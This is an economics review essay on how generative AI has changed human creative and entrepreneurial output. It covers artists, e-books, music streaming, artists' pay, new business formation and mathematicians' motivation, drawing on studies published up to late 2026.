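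Artists began to leave before AI images officially arrived, apparently in anticipation of them. In the six months after the announcement, the number of artists contributing images made without AI fell by 16%, and the number of such images fell by 14%.

Human output fell less where the law made AI harder to use. Pictures of recognisable people require a signed release, which is difficult to obtain for an AI-generated face. Human output fell by about 17% in markets that mainly contain pictures of people and by 23% in other markets.

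Goldberg and Lam warn that small, specialised markets are particularly at risk because AI production expanded most there. That expansion reduced the human share of images more in smaller markets than in larger ones, even though human output fell less in the smaller markets (13%, compared with 25%).

Branded pictures are an imperfect comparison. Before AI, 82% of new branded pictures sold, more than three times the rate in ordinary markets. A photographer who stopped taking pictures of tennis balls might also have switched to branded trainers, which would raise output in the comparison group and exaggerate the loss. This is a smaller concern because Goldberg and Lam got largely similar results when they gave more weight to branded markets with the least similar images. The count of artists working without AI is a more serious problem, because artists who switch entirely to AI drop out of it.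 The 22% fall therefore includes both people who left and people who changed their tools.

### Why other studies find larger falls

In two other studies, artists reacted to what a site did with AI before AI pictures could have taken many of their viewers. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research by Peukert and colleagues on Unsplash, a free photography site that released 25,000 images in 2020 for training commercial AI. According to Lin, photographers whose pictures were included cut their new uploads by 40% and became more likely to leave. Popular image generators had not yet appeared, so competition from AI pictures can't have caused this.

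In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese sites that took opposite positions on AI art in early 2023. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. Lofter withdrew its generator after two days, too soon for AI pictures to have flooded the site. An early version of the study found that artists published 40% to 50% fewer works on Lofter, and that the fall outlasted the generator. The researchers conclude that creators treated each policy as a signal about the future of human work on the site. In their posts, creators mentioned fear of replacement, poor quality and copyright infringement.

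Some of the rise on Graffiti Kingdom may have come from creators who took their work there from Lofter because the site promised to keep AI out. The ban came only two weeks before Lofter's launch, and creators who used several sites cut back on Lofter more than others did.

| Study | Event | Artists followed | Comparison | Change in human uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | NovelAI launches a generator suited to Pixiv's art, 2022 | All established illustrators | Comic artists | −10% |
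| Goldberg and Lam | Stock site admits AI images, 2022–23 | All contributors in the sampled markets | Markets for branded images | −20% |
| Lin | DeviantArt adds a generator, 2022 | Digital artists whose work the site had featured | Craft artists | −21% |
| Peukert and colleagues | Unsplash releases photos for AI training, 2020 | Photographers whose work editors had selected | Photographers outside the release | −40% |
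| Huang, Fu and Ghose | Lofter adds a generator, 2023 | Visual artists | Artists who had joined earlier | −40% to −50% (early version) |

Kim and colleagues argue that samples of popular or productive artists overstate the average effect. Such artists have more income and followers to lose, and those who post often have more posts to cut. The Pixiv results support this argument, since a sample of only the top 1% would have shown a fall of about 15% and missed the increase among the less productive half. The larger falls among popular creators on Unsplash and Lofter also support it.

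Popularity can't fully explain the gap, however. The Lofter study wasn't restricted to prominent artists, yet it found the largest fall. Even Pixiv's top 1% cut back less than the featured artists on DeviantArt. Who introduced the AI may better explain the remaining gap. NovelAI was an outside company, while DeviantArt, Unsplash and Lofter each did something their own artists could see as a betrayal. Posting less there was both a protest and a way for artists to protect their work.

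Averaging over all artists is the better way to estimate how many people AI discourages, but a study of the total amount of human work should give more weight to productive artists, since one illustrator in Pixiv's top 1% posts as much as a dozen typical ones.

### Paying for the pictures that AI learns from

Image generators are trained on pictures made by people, so artists who withhold their work also deprive AI developers of training material. Developers need a continuing supply of these pictures because models can deteriorate when they train on other models' output. Developers therefore have their own reason to want people to keep drawing, but each would prefer that someone else pay for it.

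Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, argue that neither of the usual legal answers would keep up the supply of new art. If developers may use everything for free, artists lose income to AI and are paid nothing for the work it was trained on. If every artist owns the training rights and can sell them, a large developer can still keep the price too low. Suppose an artist will spend 10 hours on a picture at $50 an hour, or 11 hours at $60. The extra hour would make the picture worth $100 more to the developer, but paying $60 for all 11 hours would cost $160 more ($660 instead of $500). The developer therefore keeps the lower rate, and the artist works only 10 hours.

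In Dai and colleagues' model, the most original artists suffer most. A developer prefers representative examples, so relative to the work's value to society, it underpays unusual work more than work that follows common trends. The researchers call this the "originality penalty". They also describe a "curse of precision", in which artists rely more on a model as it improves, so their pictures become more alike and the next model can learn less from them. The model can then get worse even if people keep supplying new work.

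Dai and colleagues' remedy is an intermediary that bargains with the developer on behalf of all artists. The developer would pay it a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with the artists' effort, and the intermediary would pay each artist according to how much their work adds. Because part of the payment is fixed, the developer can pay the full value of an extra hour without raising the rate for every earlier hour. The scheme assumes that the intermediary knows how hard each artist worked and what each picture contributed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and present the scheme as a benchmark, not a finished policy.

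Existing and proposed schemes face the same measurement problem. Chaimanowong explains that Shutterstock's contributor fund shares licensing revenue according to how much material each person supplied. This works only if the site can control quality or detect AI images. Otherwise, people can upload thousands of them to claim a larger share. The European Union has considered a statutory licence, which could pay independent artists whom private deals leave out, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money. Another approach would pay artists according to their influence on what a generator produces. One way to calculate that influence is to retrain the model on different subsets of the data, which is practical only for a few large suppliers.

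Under Chaimanowong's own scheme, the site shares some of its revenue with the creators of certain pictures, whatever tool they used, so it needs no AI detector. In the model, a person who works by hand chooses what to make but bears a cost, while a person who uses AI gets a random picture of whatever kind the generator tends to produce, at no cost. Without intervention, there are too many AI pictures of some subjects and too few pictures of others. If the site rewards valued subjects that are in short supply, people who work by hand will collect more of the money than AI users, because they can choose those subjects deliberately. The site can also earn more, because viewers find more of what they like.

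The scheme depends on AI users having little control over what they make. On Pixiv, they concentrated on particular franchises, which suggests they were already choosing their subjects in 2022. If a subject earned a bonus, they could generate images of it, and the advantage of working by hand would shrink.

All these proposals also assume that money would persuade artists to keep contributing. In the photographers' survey that Videomaker reports, 89.9% weren't interested in licensing their work for AI training. Some would presumably agree at a high enough price. But Unsplash's photographers had been giving their pictures away, and many contributed less when the site passed their work to AI developers. Lost income can't have been their only objection.

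## Cheaper production and new entrants: books, music and artists' jobs

Established illustrators on Pixiv posted less after an image generator arrived, but AI also lets new people in by reducing the work of production. Someone who has an idea for a novel but can't spend a year writing it can now publish one. The number of creators may therefore rise even as established creators do worse.

Suppose readers spend $1 million a year on a genre, every book earns the same, and writing one takes $10,000 worth of an author's time. Authors who write for money will keep entering until there are 100 books, each earning $10,000. If AI cuts the time to $1,000 worth, there is room for 1,000 books that earn $1,000 each. An author who still writes without AI must now earn ten times the average per book, or value the writing itself at $9,000. Real authors with loyal readers are better protected than those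 in this example, and readers may spend more when they have more to choose from.

### The flood of new books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language e-books on Amazon by searching 30 categories for each month from 2020 to 2025. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Releases of travel books grew about ninefold, while those of books on education and teaching didn't grow. US copyright registrations didn't rise similarly up to 2024, so the increase was largely in self-publishing on Amazon.

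Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. The share of new books with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The growth in releases points to a similar figure, since two thirds of new books are extra if 100,000 of the 300,000 released each month would have appeared anyway. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. But no detector can identify who thought of the plot, so a person may still have contributed a lot to a book with AI text.

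Sales figures for millions of books are hard to get, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings instead. Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To correct for this, the researchers checked the same books in February and April 2026, worked out how fast ratings build up at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. They call the result quality, but it measures only how many people chose a book.

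By this measure, the average new book got worse. Books with AI text drew 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. But there were so many new books that more of them found readers. The 500th most-read new book in a category now has more readers than the 500th had before AI, while the top 200 are no more widely read than before. The gains are therefore among modest sellers. In the January version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the book in 1,000th place typically sells 57 copies in five years.

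They valued the extra choice by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what readers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Compared with a market with only the books that had no AI text, the full list of new releases gave readers 0.4% more surplus in 2023, 3.3% more in 2024 and 7.2% more in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The January version had suggested gains of a quarter to a half, but it compared whole periods before and after AI, and its method could not identify which books contained AI text.

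Even 7% may be too high. In this kind of model an extra book can only help readers, so the estimate leaves out the time they spend sorting through books they don't want. It also assumes that people would have written the same books without AI.

### What happened to authors

Most of the new AI text came from new authors. More than 40% of the books by people who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Some newcomers published more books than anyone could write by hand. One had 456 titles in the January data, with 37 ratings in total.

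The low readership of AI books is mostly due to who writes them. In 2023, books with AI text had 89% fewer ratings than other books in a sample that followed individual authors. Among books by the same author, the gap was about 35%, and it narrowed over the next two years. AI makes it possible for many people to publish who would have had few readers anyway, so the popularity of their books is a poor guide to how the tools affect an experienced novelist.

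To find out whether established authors were leaving, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book published since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as women sleuths and US travel. They tracked authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how output normally changes over a career. These authors' releases were stable until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. According to the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the increase came from books with AI text, while their output of books without it stayed level. Established authors' contribution therefore rose if books written with AI count as human work, and held steady if they don't. Either way, there was no fall like the one found among illustrators.

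These are totals for whole groups of authors, however. If a third of the authors had quit and the rest had published 50% more, the total would be the same. The study also has no comparison group unaffected by AI, so it can't show what these authors would have published otherwise.

Authors' incomes may have fallen even though their output held up. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* matched 14,419 self-published novels to daily Amazon sales. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter rose 19-fold while revenue rose only ninefold. That comparison exaggerates the fall in revenue per book, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so grew from three months of releases in the first quarter to more than three years of them in the last. Even with a constant flow of new books, the sample would have grown 13-fold, and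 revenue per book would probably have fallen because older books tend to sell less.

The same researchers compared sales more fairly by counting only each book's advance orders and first 90 days on sale. Among books without AI text that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose 35%. AI text had reached that genre later and less than the others, which the researchers take as evidence against a general slump. But this is only one genre, and readers may have been turning to fantasy for other reasons.

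Books without AI text also had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers pay about $12 a month however much they read, so borrowing an AI book costs them nothing extra.

The two book studies are compatible because one measures output and the other measures revenue. An author whose revenue per book falls by 20% can keep the same income by publishing 25% more books. AI makes that easier, and an author who writes without it may earn less.

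### Music that few people play

The French streaming service Deezer has used its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. In April 2025 it was receiving about 20,000 a day, or 18% of uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By January 2026 it was receiving 60,000 a day, or 39% (Music In Africa, *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*). The AI share passed half for the first time in July (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, which made up more than half of uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

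These figures also show how many other tracks people uploaded:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated tracks a day | 20,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | 18% | 39% | about 50% |
| All other tracks a day | about 91,000 | about 94,000 | about 90,000 |

AI uploads more than quadrupled while other uploads barely changed, so the human share of new tracks fell from 82% to about 50% with no visible fall in human output. The last row is only a rough guide to human music, since it includes tracks made partly with AI and any AI tracks the software missed.

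Listeners rarely play the AI tracks, which account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. More than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music are fully AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Tracks that nobody plays take no listening time from other musicians, so musicians need not lose listeners even if many AI tracks are uploaded.

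However, comparing half of uploads with 3% of streams makes AI music look less popular than it is. The uploads are all new, while the streams include decades of older songs, which new human tracks also have to compete with. Streaming services also limit AI music's exposure. Deezer leaves it out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and Spotify has removed more than 50 million AI and spam tracks from its recommendations (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Sound quality may not be the obstacle, since 97% of people in a blind test for Deezer couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. If the services changed their policies, AI music might gain listeners quickly.

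Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties, and AI makes the tracks almost free to produce. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI music would be only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer, which is close to Apple's figure. AI tracks would account for only a tenth to a third of Deezer's fraudulent streams.

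Fake plays can reduce musicians' royalties even when their audience stays the same, because streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool. If a service divides $1 million among 100 million real streams, each earns a cent. Adding 10 million fake streams would cut that to about 0.9 cents. The harm depends on how many fakes go undetected, since Deezer pays nothing for the ones it catches. 9to5Mac reports that Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025 and returned the royalties to the pool.

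A study for CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. Genuine listening to AI music is still below 1% of the total, so a loss of that size would require either a very fast change in what people play or large losses outside streaming, for example in music for advertisements.

### Artists' pay and lost commissions

Some artists earn a living by selling individual books or songs, but many have jobs in design studios, publishers or film companies. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) asked whether US artists in occupations more exposed to AI fared worse after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. His exposure index estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could do or help with. He compared more and less exposed occupations from 2017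 to 2024, using an employer survey of jobs and wages and the American Community Survey, a large household survey that includes self-employed people.

Makridis found little sign that exposure to AI lowered artists' earnings through 2023, with most estimates close to zero and some slightly positive. The effect on employment is less clear, because in some versions of the analysis the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023. He suggests that AI was changing what artists did at work before it changed their pay. In a Gallup survey that followed workers from 2023 to 2025, artists mainly used AI to find ideas and support their creative work, and rarely to make the finished piece. Pay may also be slow to show an effect because employers can delay hiring or cancel a contract well before they cut anyone's salary.

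These results come from early in the spread of generative AI, and the index measures exposure poorly for some kinds of art. A language model can do much of a copywriter's work, so writers rank as highly exposed. Illustrators work mostly with pictures and may rank lower, so a fall in their pay could make the exposed occupations look better by comparison.

By contrast, 58% of the photographers in the survey reported by Videomaker said they had lost commissions to generative AI. Both findings could be true, because the survey counts photographers who lost any work at all, while Makridis measures how much exposed artists earned relative to others. If each of those photographers lost 5% of a year's income, average income would fall by 2.9%, which is easy to miss in a national survey.

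Averages can also hide larger losses among beginners. Suppose eight established artists earn $50,000 each and two beginners earn $15,000 each, for an average of $43,000. If the beginners find no work and take other jobs, the average among the remaining artists rises to $50,000, even though nobody's pay has gone up and a fifth of the artists have left. Slower employment growth is consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners, though it could have other causes.

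The employer survey covers only payroll jobs, so it misses freelancers. The household survey includes them, but an artist who loses half her commissions and makes up the income by working in a café may still appear with the same total earnings, or be counted as a café worker. Makridis's results make a general collapse in artists' pay before 2024 unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about freelancers. The fall in revenue per self-published novel suggests that some freelancers were losing income by 2025.

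### Would buyers pay more for human work?

Human artists could keep their incomes in a flooded market if buyers paid extra for work they knew a person had made. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% said they wanted labels on AI music, and 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks (Wendel, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 2026). Interest in AI music also fell between May and November in a survey by the data company Luminate (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026).

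But survey answers are a weak guide to what people would pay. In Deezer's survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one such track, so they can't have been paying extra to avoid it. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its detection software to other companies.

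In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample of Amazon books, those without AI text cost $16.53 on average and those with it cost $7.93. The gap more likely reflects who wrote and published the books than a preference for human writing, because Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell buyers, so most had no way of knowing which kind they were getting. Hachette's decision to cancel the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026, after an outside analysis found that AI had written most of it, is slightly more informative about what buyers want. Hachette may have feared lost sales, though it could equally have worried about copyright or its reputation with authors.

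A premium also depends on whether buyers can trust the label. In the Deezer survey, 54% objected to a favourite artist making a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering, so "human-made" would need a definition. Deezer planned to introduce a filter in December 2026 that would let listeners remove fully AI-generated songs from their search results. Its chief executive told Reuters that the filter won't cover partly AI-made tracks, which are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026). The filter will show how many listeners choose to avoid AI music when doing so is free. To learn what human work is worth to them, a seller would have to offer the same song or book at different prices and tell only some buyers who made it.

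## Starting a business when everyone has the same AI

A novelist who pays for her own editing and advertising and hopes to earn the money back is running a small business. Founders of other firms do the same on a larger scale. They contribute by spotting an opportunity, bearing the risk of pursuing it, and building an organisation that can deliver the product.

AI helps most with building the organisation. A new firm used to pay a developer for its website, a freelancer for its text, an agency for its advertisements and a part-timer to answer the phone and keep the books. Generative AI now produces first drafts of all this work for a monthly subscription, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds legal documents and business plans to the list. An AI agent can also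 look for opportunities, for example by searching thousands of customer reviews for problems that no product solves, but people still bear the financial risk because the agent has no money of its own to lose.

If an AI agent finds a gap in the market, builds an online shop to fill it and runs the shop, the owner has only put up the money and taken the risk. In a count of new firms, that shop would still be indistinguishable from one whose founder did everything herself.

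Cheap software, advice and marketing should bring more people into business, especially those who couldn't afford staff. But competitors can buy the same tools, so a rival can copy a new app within weeks and undercut its price. A large firm already has customers and can build in-house what it would once have bought from a start-up. AI agents working for established firms could also fill gaps in the market before any outsider notices them.

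### When founding still pays

Suppose an app costs $60,000 to launch, including the founder's unpaid time, and earns $5,000 a month for 24 months, until imitators compete the profit away. AI halves the cost but also lets imitators catch up after eight months.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Months of profit | 24 | 8 |
| Total profit at $5,000 a month | $120,000 | $40,000 |
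| Gain if the app succeeds | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Monthly profit needed to break even | $2,500 | $3,750 |
| Chance of success needed at $5,000 a month | 50% | 75% |

Founding still pays if the app is sure to succeed, but the gain is only a sixth of what it was. An idea that would earn $3,000 a month used to be worth pursuing and no longer is. In general, founding pays if

chance of success × monthly profit × months of profit > cost of starting

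If the chance of success and the monthly profit stay the same, AI makes more ideas worth pursuing only when it cuts the cost by a larger fraction than it shortens the profitable period. In this example, it halves the cost but shortens the profitable period by two thirds. The cost would have to fall to $20,000 to bring the break-even profit back to $2,500 a month.

Cheaper failure alone doesn't make starting the business worthwhile. With a 50% chance of success, the founder used to break even on average and now loses $10,000 per attempt, so making more attempts only loses more money. She does better if AI lets her test the idea first. Suppose she can spend $5,000 to find out whether customers want the app before she spends the other $25,000. Half the time she stops there and loses $5,000, and half the time she goes ahead and gains $10,000, so on average she gains $2,500.

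Founders do better still if they have something slow to copy, such as a licence, a trusted name or data no rival has. If imitators still needed 24 months, the founder of the successful app would gain $90,000 at the new lower cost. AI could therefore favour businesses that depend on premises, permits or reputation over those that are mostly software.

The eight-month figure is invented, and there is much less evidence on how far AI has shortened the period of profit than on how it has affected art or science. Researchers could count the same Pixiv illustrators' posts before and after an image generator arrived, and they can track scientists' careers through publication records. But they have no similar record of founders who drop an idea because they expect others to copy it.

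### Smaller firms and smaller teams

Cai and colleagues used records of more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and, within each city, compared cells where inventors had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with cells where nobody had. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. Across the country, that adds up to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms.

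Small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan, account for the whole increase, while entry by larger firms fell. Entry rose most in sectors that can apply AI directly, such as retail, business services and online platforms, and fell slightly in construction and manufacturing. A smaller share of founders in the AI-patent cells had started another firm in the previous three years, which suggests that AI helped beginners.

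Founding teams also shrank, so the number of founders grew more slowly than the number of firms. For example, if the number of firms rises from 1,000 to 1,250 while the average founding team shrinks from 2 people to 1.6, the total number of founders stays at 2,000.

China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and business districts may have recovered faster than the neighbourhoods around them. Cai and colleagues answer this objection well by showing that cells with many patents in other fields saw no comparable increase. A surge in enthusiasm and investment directed at AI districts is harder to rule out. The 6% estimate is also too high if some founders registered in an AI district instead of the one next door, and too low if AI also helped founders in the comparison cells.

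A comparison of industries found a similar effect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports an estimate by the economists Marchesi and Tang that firm formation rose by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm. The increase was concentrated where experimentation matters most, which fits the example of the $5,000 test. The new firms were also more likely to survive and grow, which suggests that AI is not mainly producing throwaway businesses. However, payroll at newly opened workplaces does not yet rise with exposure to AI.

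None of these figures measures invention. A firm that makes an original app and ten firms that copy it count as 11 new firms. Faster imitation could therefore raise the number of firms while discouraging the people who have new ideas.

### The same adviser for strong and weak businesses

Cheap advice could help people after they have started a business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. The researchers randomly gave half of the owners a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4, instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and gave the other half a standard business guide.

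Otis and colleagues found no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses started out weaker did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and owners of stronger businesses may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which a study of a few hundred small businesses could easily miss.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues explain that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out. Cutting prices, for example, may help a shop with idle stock but ruin one that barely covers its costs. Knowing which advice to ignore becomes more valuable when everyone has the same adviser. Here, AI complemented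 good judgement and harmed owners who lacked it.

This is an early result, from a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, advised existing business owners by text message. An agent that reads the firm's accounts could give better advice, but one that also acts on that advice could carry out a bad idea faster.

Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes a newer trial of a different kind of help, with 515 start-ups in an accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. The start-ups were more advanced than the Kenyan shops, since over half had customers and about a third had raised outside money. The researchers tested whether teaching founders to search more widely for uses of AI would help. According to Buteau, it helped them get past bottlenecks in how their firms were organised. For example, a firm that can now build several prototypes at once needs a different team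 structure to test them all. So even ambitious founders did not automatically know how to use tools that anyone could buy.

AI can also train people before they start a business. Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, randomly assigned students in summer entrepreneurship programmes to practise with simulated AI colleagues. These students wrote significantly better business plans than students given standard AI tools. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and a better plan may not lead to a better firm. Trials of AI advisers are also registered for entrepreneurs in Uganda (Anderson, 2026, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*) and for unregistered firms in Indonesia (*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*).

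The people AI draws into business may not be the ones it helps most. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, cites a finding by Cao and Bhatia that AI raised entry most among founders without management experience or advanced business education. If the Kenyan pattern also holds for new firms, some of these founders will be the least able to tell good advice from bad. But inexperienced founders don't necessarily have poor judgement, and the Kenyan study divided owners by their results rather than their experience.

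### More applications, few employers

Americans filed 501,609 applications for new businesses in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above half a million. The monthly average since January 2025 is about 70% higher than in 2018 and 2019. Duprey calls AI the most likely reason, but applications had already surged in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. AI is a more plausible explanation for the latest rise, from 385,555 in January 2025 to 513,819 in September 2025, though the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

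Most of these businesses will never employ anyone. The figures are counts of requests for a tax number, and only 34,131 of October's applicants (6.8%) said they planned to pay wages. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of the applications (5.6%) to become businesses with employees within a year. That share has averaged 10.2% since 2005, according to the consumer site Finder.

Applications with planned wages have also fallen recently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) counted 38,235 that month. October's figure was about 11% lower, even though total applications were 1% higher. The comparison is rough because the bureau revised its data in November. Applications from businesses likely to hire have still grown since 2019, but more slowly than other applications. Retail Insider's *U.S. Business Applications Most Likely to Hire Reach 1.72 Million* (2026)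 puts them about 31% above their 2019 level in the year to June.

It will take years to learn how many of the recent applicants became employers. As of March 2026, the Census Bureau had actual one-year results only for applications filed up to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. For later applications, it uses a statistical model based on earlier applicants, which may predict too many employers if AI now lets founders manage without staff.

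More founders are also starting alone. Among new US start-ups that use Carta, a company that manages share ownership, 23.7% had one founder in 2019, according to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025). The proportion reached 31% in 2024 and about 36% in 2025, according to its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026). The proportion has doubled in ten years, so the trend began well before generative AI, but it has sped up. The proportion rose by about five percentage points in 2025, compared with about seven over the previous five years.

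Other companies' figures differ because they have different customers. CTech reports that, in data from the firm altshare, nearly a quarter of new start-ups had a single founder in the second quarter of 2026, almost double the share four years earlier. The organisation Solo Founders (2026) cites a figure of 63% for companies incorporated in the same quarter through Stripe Atlas, an online service for setting up a company.

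Solo founders still get a disproportionately small share of venture capital (Walker, 2025, *VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They*). Investors may distrust founders who work alone, or these founders may need less money because AI does work they would otherwise hire people to do.

A one-person firm can involve less human work than the firm it replaces. Counts of founders leave out the developers, freelancers and part-time bookkeepers who also helped to build new businesses. There is some evidence that these people haven't lost this work yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which found that clients still pay people for tasks AI could perform. Both companies have a commercial interest in that result.

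### Founders who couldn't find a job

Some people start a business because they see an opportunity, and others because nobody will hire them. Both raise the number of founders, but in the first case starting a business has become more attractive, while in the second the person's best alternative has become worse.

The second group may be growing. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organisations that study work and skills. It found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring, not layoffs.

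AI is only one possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued. Job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

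Between January 2025 and October 2026, Americans filed about 4.5 million more business applications than they would have at the 2018–19 rate. Even a gap of 1.5 million white-collar jobs would explain only a third of that increase, assuming each missing job led one person to file an application.

Hiring has also begun to recover. Professional and business services added about 70,000 of the 165,000 new US jobs in October (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). Finance and professional services also led a rise in job openings that month (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). If business applications stay high while office hiring improves, failed job searches will become a less convincing explanation for them.

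Many founders may belong to neither group. Unemployment was only 4.1% in October, but consumer confidence was low, and Duprey suggests that people with jobs are building a backup income in case they lose them. Applications for a tax number don't record why someone is starting a business. An analyst who opens a consultancy after a year of rejections therefore looks the same in the data as one who left a good job to do it, though the first may close her firm as soon as an employer makes her an offer.

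## Motivation and recognition: mathematicians in 2026

Unlike an analyst who can't find a job, a mathematician with a university post keeps her income when an AI system solves the problem she has been working on. But she may not want to start on another, because part of her reward was being first, knowing that the field needed her, or working out the answer herself. The Go champion Lee Sedol gave up professional play for a similar reason.

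Suppose a proof will take a mathematician 12 months, and each month there is a 1% chance that someone else finishes it. Her chance of being first is 0.99^12, or 89%. If rivals with AI raise the monthly risk to 10%, her chance falls to 0.9^12, or 28%. If she values the recognition for a first proof at $20,000, its expected value to her falls from about $17,700 to $5,600. She may do something else with her time, even though her pay is the same and she enjoys the work just as much.

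The risk affects long projects most. At 10% a month, she still has an 81% chance of being first on a problem that takes two months, but only an 8% chance on one that takes two years. She might therefore switch to shorter problems before she considers quitting. She could also use AI herself. If it cut her 12-month project to two months, her chance of being first would rise to 81%, but she would no longer be working out the proof on her own.

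In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) reports that the mathematicians he talks to seem less worried about jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics. Most of them chose the subject because they enjoy thinking, and it is hard to keep struggling with a question that ChatGPT can answer in seconds. The temptation to look up the answer makes this hard even for someone with no rival.

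### What AI solved between March and November

As of March 2026, the blogger seewoo5 had not seen AI solve any major open problem that most mathematicians had heard of (*Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, 2026). By the end of July, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, AI had produced a result on what the mathematician Noga Alon called "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. Anthropic's Claude Fable had also found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be inverted.

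On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten more open problems. The next day, Coda Story reports, Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, published an essay calling large language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community". But Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, where the field had just held its main international congress, and many were optimistic. Later in August, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were still "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

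That judgement was out of date within weeks. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are the best-known list of hard open questions in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the work reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

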